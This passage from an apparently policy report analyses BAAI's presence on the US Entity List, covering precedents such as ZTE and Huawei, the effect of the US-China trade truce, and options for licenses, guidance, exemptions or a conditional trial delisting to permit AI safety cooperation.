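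ZTE, a maker of telecommunications equipment, got off the list by settling a criminal case. BIS listed it in March 2016 for a scheme to send American goods to Iran, but within weeks gave its suppliers a temporary license to keep selling to it. ZTE pleaded guilty, agreed to penalties of about $1.19 billion and left the list in March 2017. BAAI cannot get off the list this way because the government has not charged it with breaking any law.

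### Export controls in the trade truce

The US government has shown since 2025 that it will bargain over some export controls. The clearest case is the rule on companies at least half owned by listed organizations. BIS suspended it in November 2025, after the United States and China agreed to a trade truce in South Korea. The suspension and the truce now both expire on 10 January 2027.

China has made matching concessions. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reported on 9 November that the commerce ministry would suspend measures against 11 American organizations for another two months. The measures had included bans on trade with China and new investment there. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported the same extension for organizations that China had barred from receiving goods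 with both civilian and military uses. Both suspensions are only partial, because Chinese companies must still apply for approval before dealing with the organizations.

Under the truce, China suspended measures against organizations it had named. The United States instead suspended a general rule, and that suspension can help companies that BAAI owns but not the academy itself. The United States does not appear to have removed any named Chinese organization from the Entity List as part of the truce.

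The administration has also been reluctant to add names. In June 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report that the committee had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but that Commerce had not gone ahead because the administration wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. A researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quoted by 齐, said the pause in additions since October 2025 was the longest in more than ten years. One of Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies.

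If the committee had considered BAAI a few months later, the academy's listing might have been approved but left unpublished, like DeepSeek's. The delay in publishing such listings suggests that the government now judges new ones partly by their effect on relations with China, but this does not help an organization already on the list. If Commerce does nothing, BAAI will remain on the list even though DeepSeek is kept off it.

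Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) quoted experts who called the delay "a positive signal". But the week before, the Pentagon had added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its own list. Space War's *Beijing says 'firmly opposed' to US blacklist of Chinese companies*, an AFP report, noted that the Pentagon had published a similar list in February and quickly withdrawn it without explanation. The Pentagon also votes on the Entity List, so BAAI would need its support to have the listing changed.

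### Requests for delisting and the 2026 summits

Chinese participants at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 asked American visitors for removals from US lists more often than for anything else. Graylin and colleagues report that the participants saw removals as a small concession for Washington and highly symbolic for Beijing. The request covered sanctions lists, export-control lists and lists of companies that the United States considers risky. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against their own designations. Huawei, which had accepted that its listing was permanent, was not part of the request.

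The visitors did not mention BAAI. Alibaba and Tencent have large businesses to protect and can afford lobbyists, and the Chinese government has economic reasons to press their cases first. The academy's best argument is that delisting it would help safety cooperation. But Graylin also heard that Chinese regulators care more about information control than about losing control of AI, so Beijing may not give that argument much weight.

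The later summits did not settle the matter. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs from the September meeting in Washington. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) included technology competition among the questions the leaders left unresolved. In Shenzhen in November, they agreed to write an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). China's official account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, and the new American rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect the same day.

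Officials may prefer to start with easier subjects. George Chen, a consultant who spoke to Ng in Shenzhen, said that progress was easier on farm trade than on export controls and could help build trust. The next chance is the Group of 20 meeting in Miami in mid-December, where the two governments may extend the truce. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) expected little substantial progress there, and members of Congress from both parties want a tougher policy. BAAI is unlikely to be removed from the list in the next few months.

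### Ways to narrow the effects

The government could help safety researchers without removing BAAI from the Entity List. Most of the options would leave BAAI's entry unchanged, so they would not require a unanimous vote. But the Pentagon's funding rules would still apply to BAAI, because they cover every organization on the list.

| Option | Who would have to agree | What would become lawful | Would the Pentagon's funding rules still apply? |
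|---|---|---|---|
| License for named safety work | BIS, after other departments review the application | Sending the items named in the license | Yes |
| Written guidance on meetings | BIS | Nothing new | Yes |
| General exemption for safety work | BIS, probably after consulting other departments | Sharing some private safety material with any listed organization | Yes |
| Conditional trial delisting | Every department on the committee | Most ordinary exports, during the trial | No, if BIS took the name off the list |

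**A license for named safety work.** Under current policy, an American laboratory could, for example, apply for a license to send BAAI its private code for testing whether a model can copy itself to another server. The presumption of denial allows exceptions. No one appears to have publicly proposed such a license for BAAI, although applications are confidential.

Huawei offers a partial precedent. From May 2019 to August 2020, a temporary general license let companies tell Huawei about security flaws in its equipment, among other things. For the first few months it also covered work on standards for 5G mobile networks. The government issued it mainly to help American telephone companies that relied on Huawei equipment, and no American industry depends on BAAI in that way.

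The main objection is that BIS could not control what the academy did with the code afterwards. An applicant would therefore have a better chance of approval with a test of whether a model escapes human oversight than with a test of its hacking ability. A small safety organization might decide that one project did not justify the legal work.

BIS could publish a page or two of guidance on conferences and dialogues, confirming which kinds of contact with the academy need no license and giving examples of technical details that participants should not share. No one seems to have proposed such guidance for BAAI specifically, though Xiao Qian has called more generally for researchers to be able to meet without fear of regulatory trouble.

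Guidance would permit nothing new but could still be useful, as the Commerce Department's 2019 reply to the IEEE about Huawei was. Officials might object that issuing it would seem to endorse an institute they accuse of military work. A careless participant could also read it as permission to discuss anything. Organizers can already send BIS the agenda of a planned meeting and ask for an advisory opinion.

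BIS could create a general exemption that lets researchers share unpublished safety tests with listed organizations, modeled on the one that lets them share some technology while they write a technical standard. Researchers could then send these tests to every member of CnAISDA, including BAAI. This idea does not seem to have a public sponsor.

An exemption for safety work would be hard to write well. Standards work is meant to produce a public document that officials can check, whereas safety researchers often need to keep a test secret. "Safety" is also a loose category. The exemption would also cover Huawei and Chinese arms makers unless BIS excluded them. BIS took more than a year after listing Huawei to write the first standards exception, even with pressure from large American companies, which have much more influence than safety organizations.

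Graylin proposes a "conditional pilot delisting" for a few non-sensitive firms. The United States could relist them if they broke the conditions. He does not name BAAI, which may not count as non-sensitive because it is accused of developing military chips. If it qualified, the conditions could include disclosing its chip customers and accepting inspections. BAAI could then buy ordinary servers and software again, though not the advanced chips that need a license for any Chinese buyer.

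Skeptics quoted in the same article object that delisting "transfers real capability in exchange for goodwill". The United States could relist BAAI, but that would not recover the servers or code it had received in the meantime. Graylin agrees with the skeptics about Beijing's motives but thinks a trial would still improve on the present situation by giving Washington something new to verify. This argument is strong in BAAI's case, since inspections might show whether it works for the military.

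ZTE's history suggests that such conditions can be enforced. In April 2018, a year after its removal, BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved and cut it off from American goods. The Trump administration restored its access that July, after ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion and replace its leadership.

A trial delisting would also have to last long enough for researchers to use it. Few universities would start a three-year project with BAAI if the delisting came up for renewal every two months, as China's suspensions now do.
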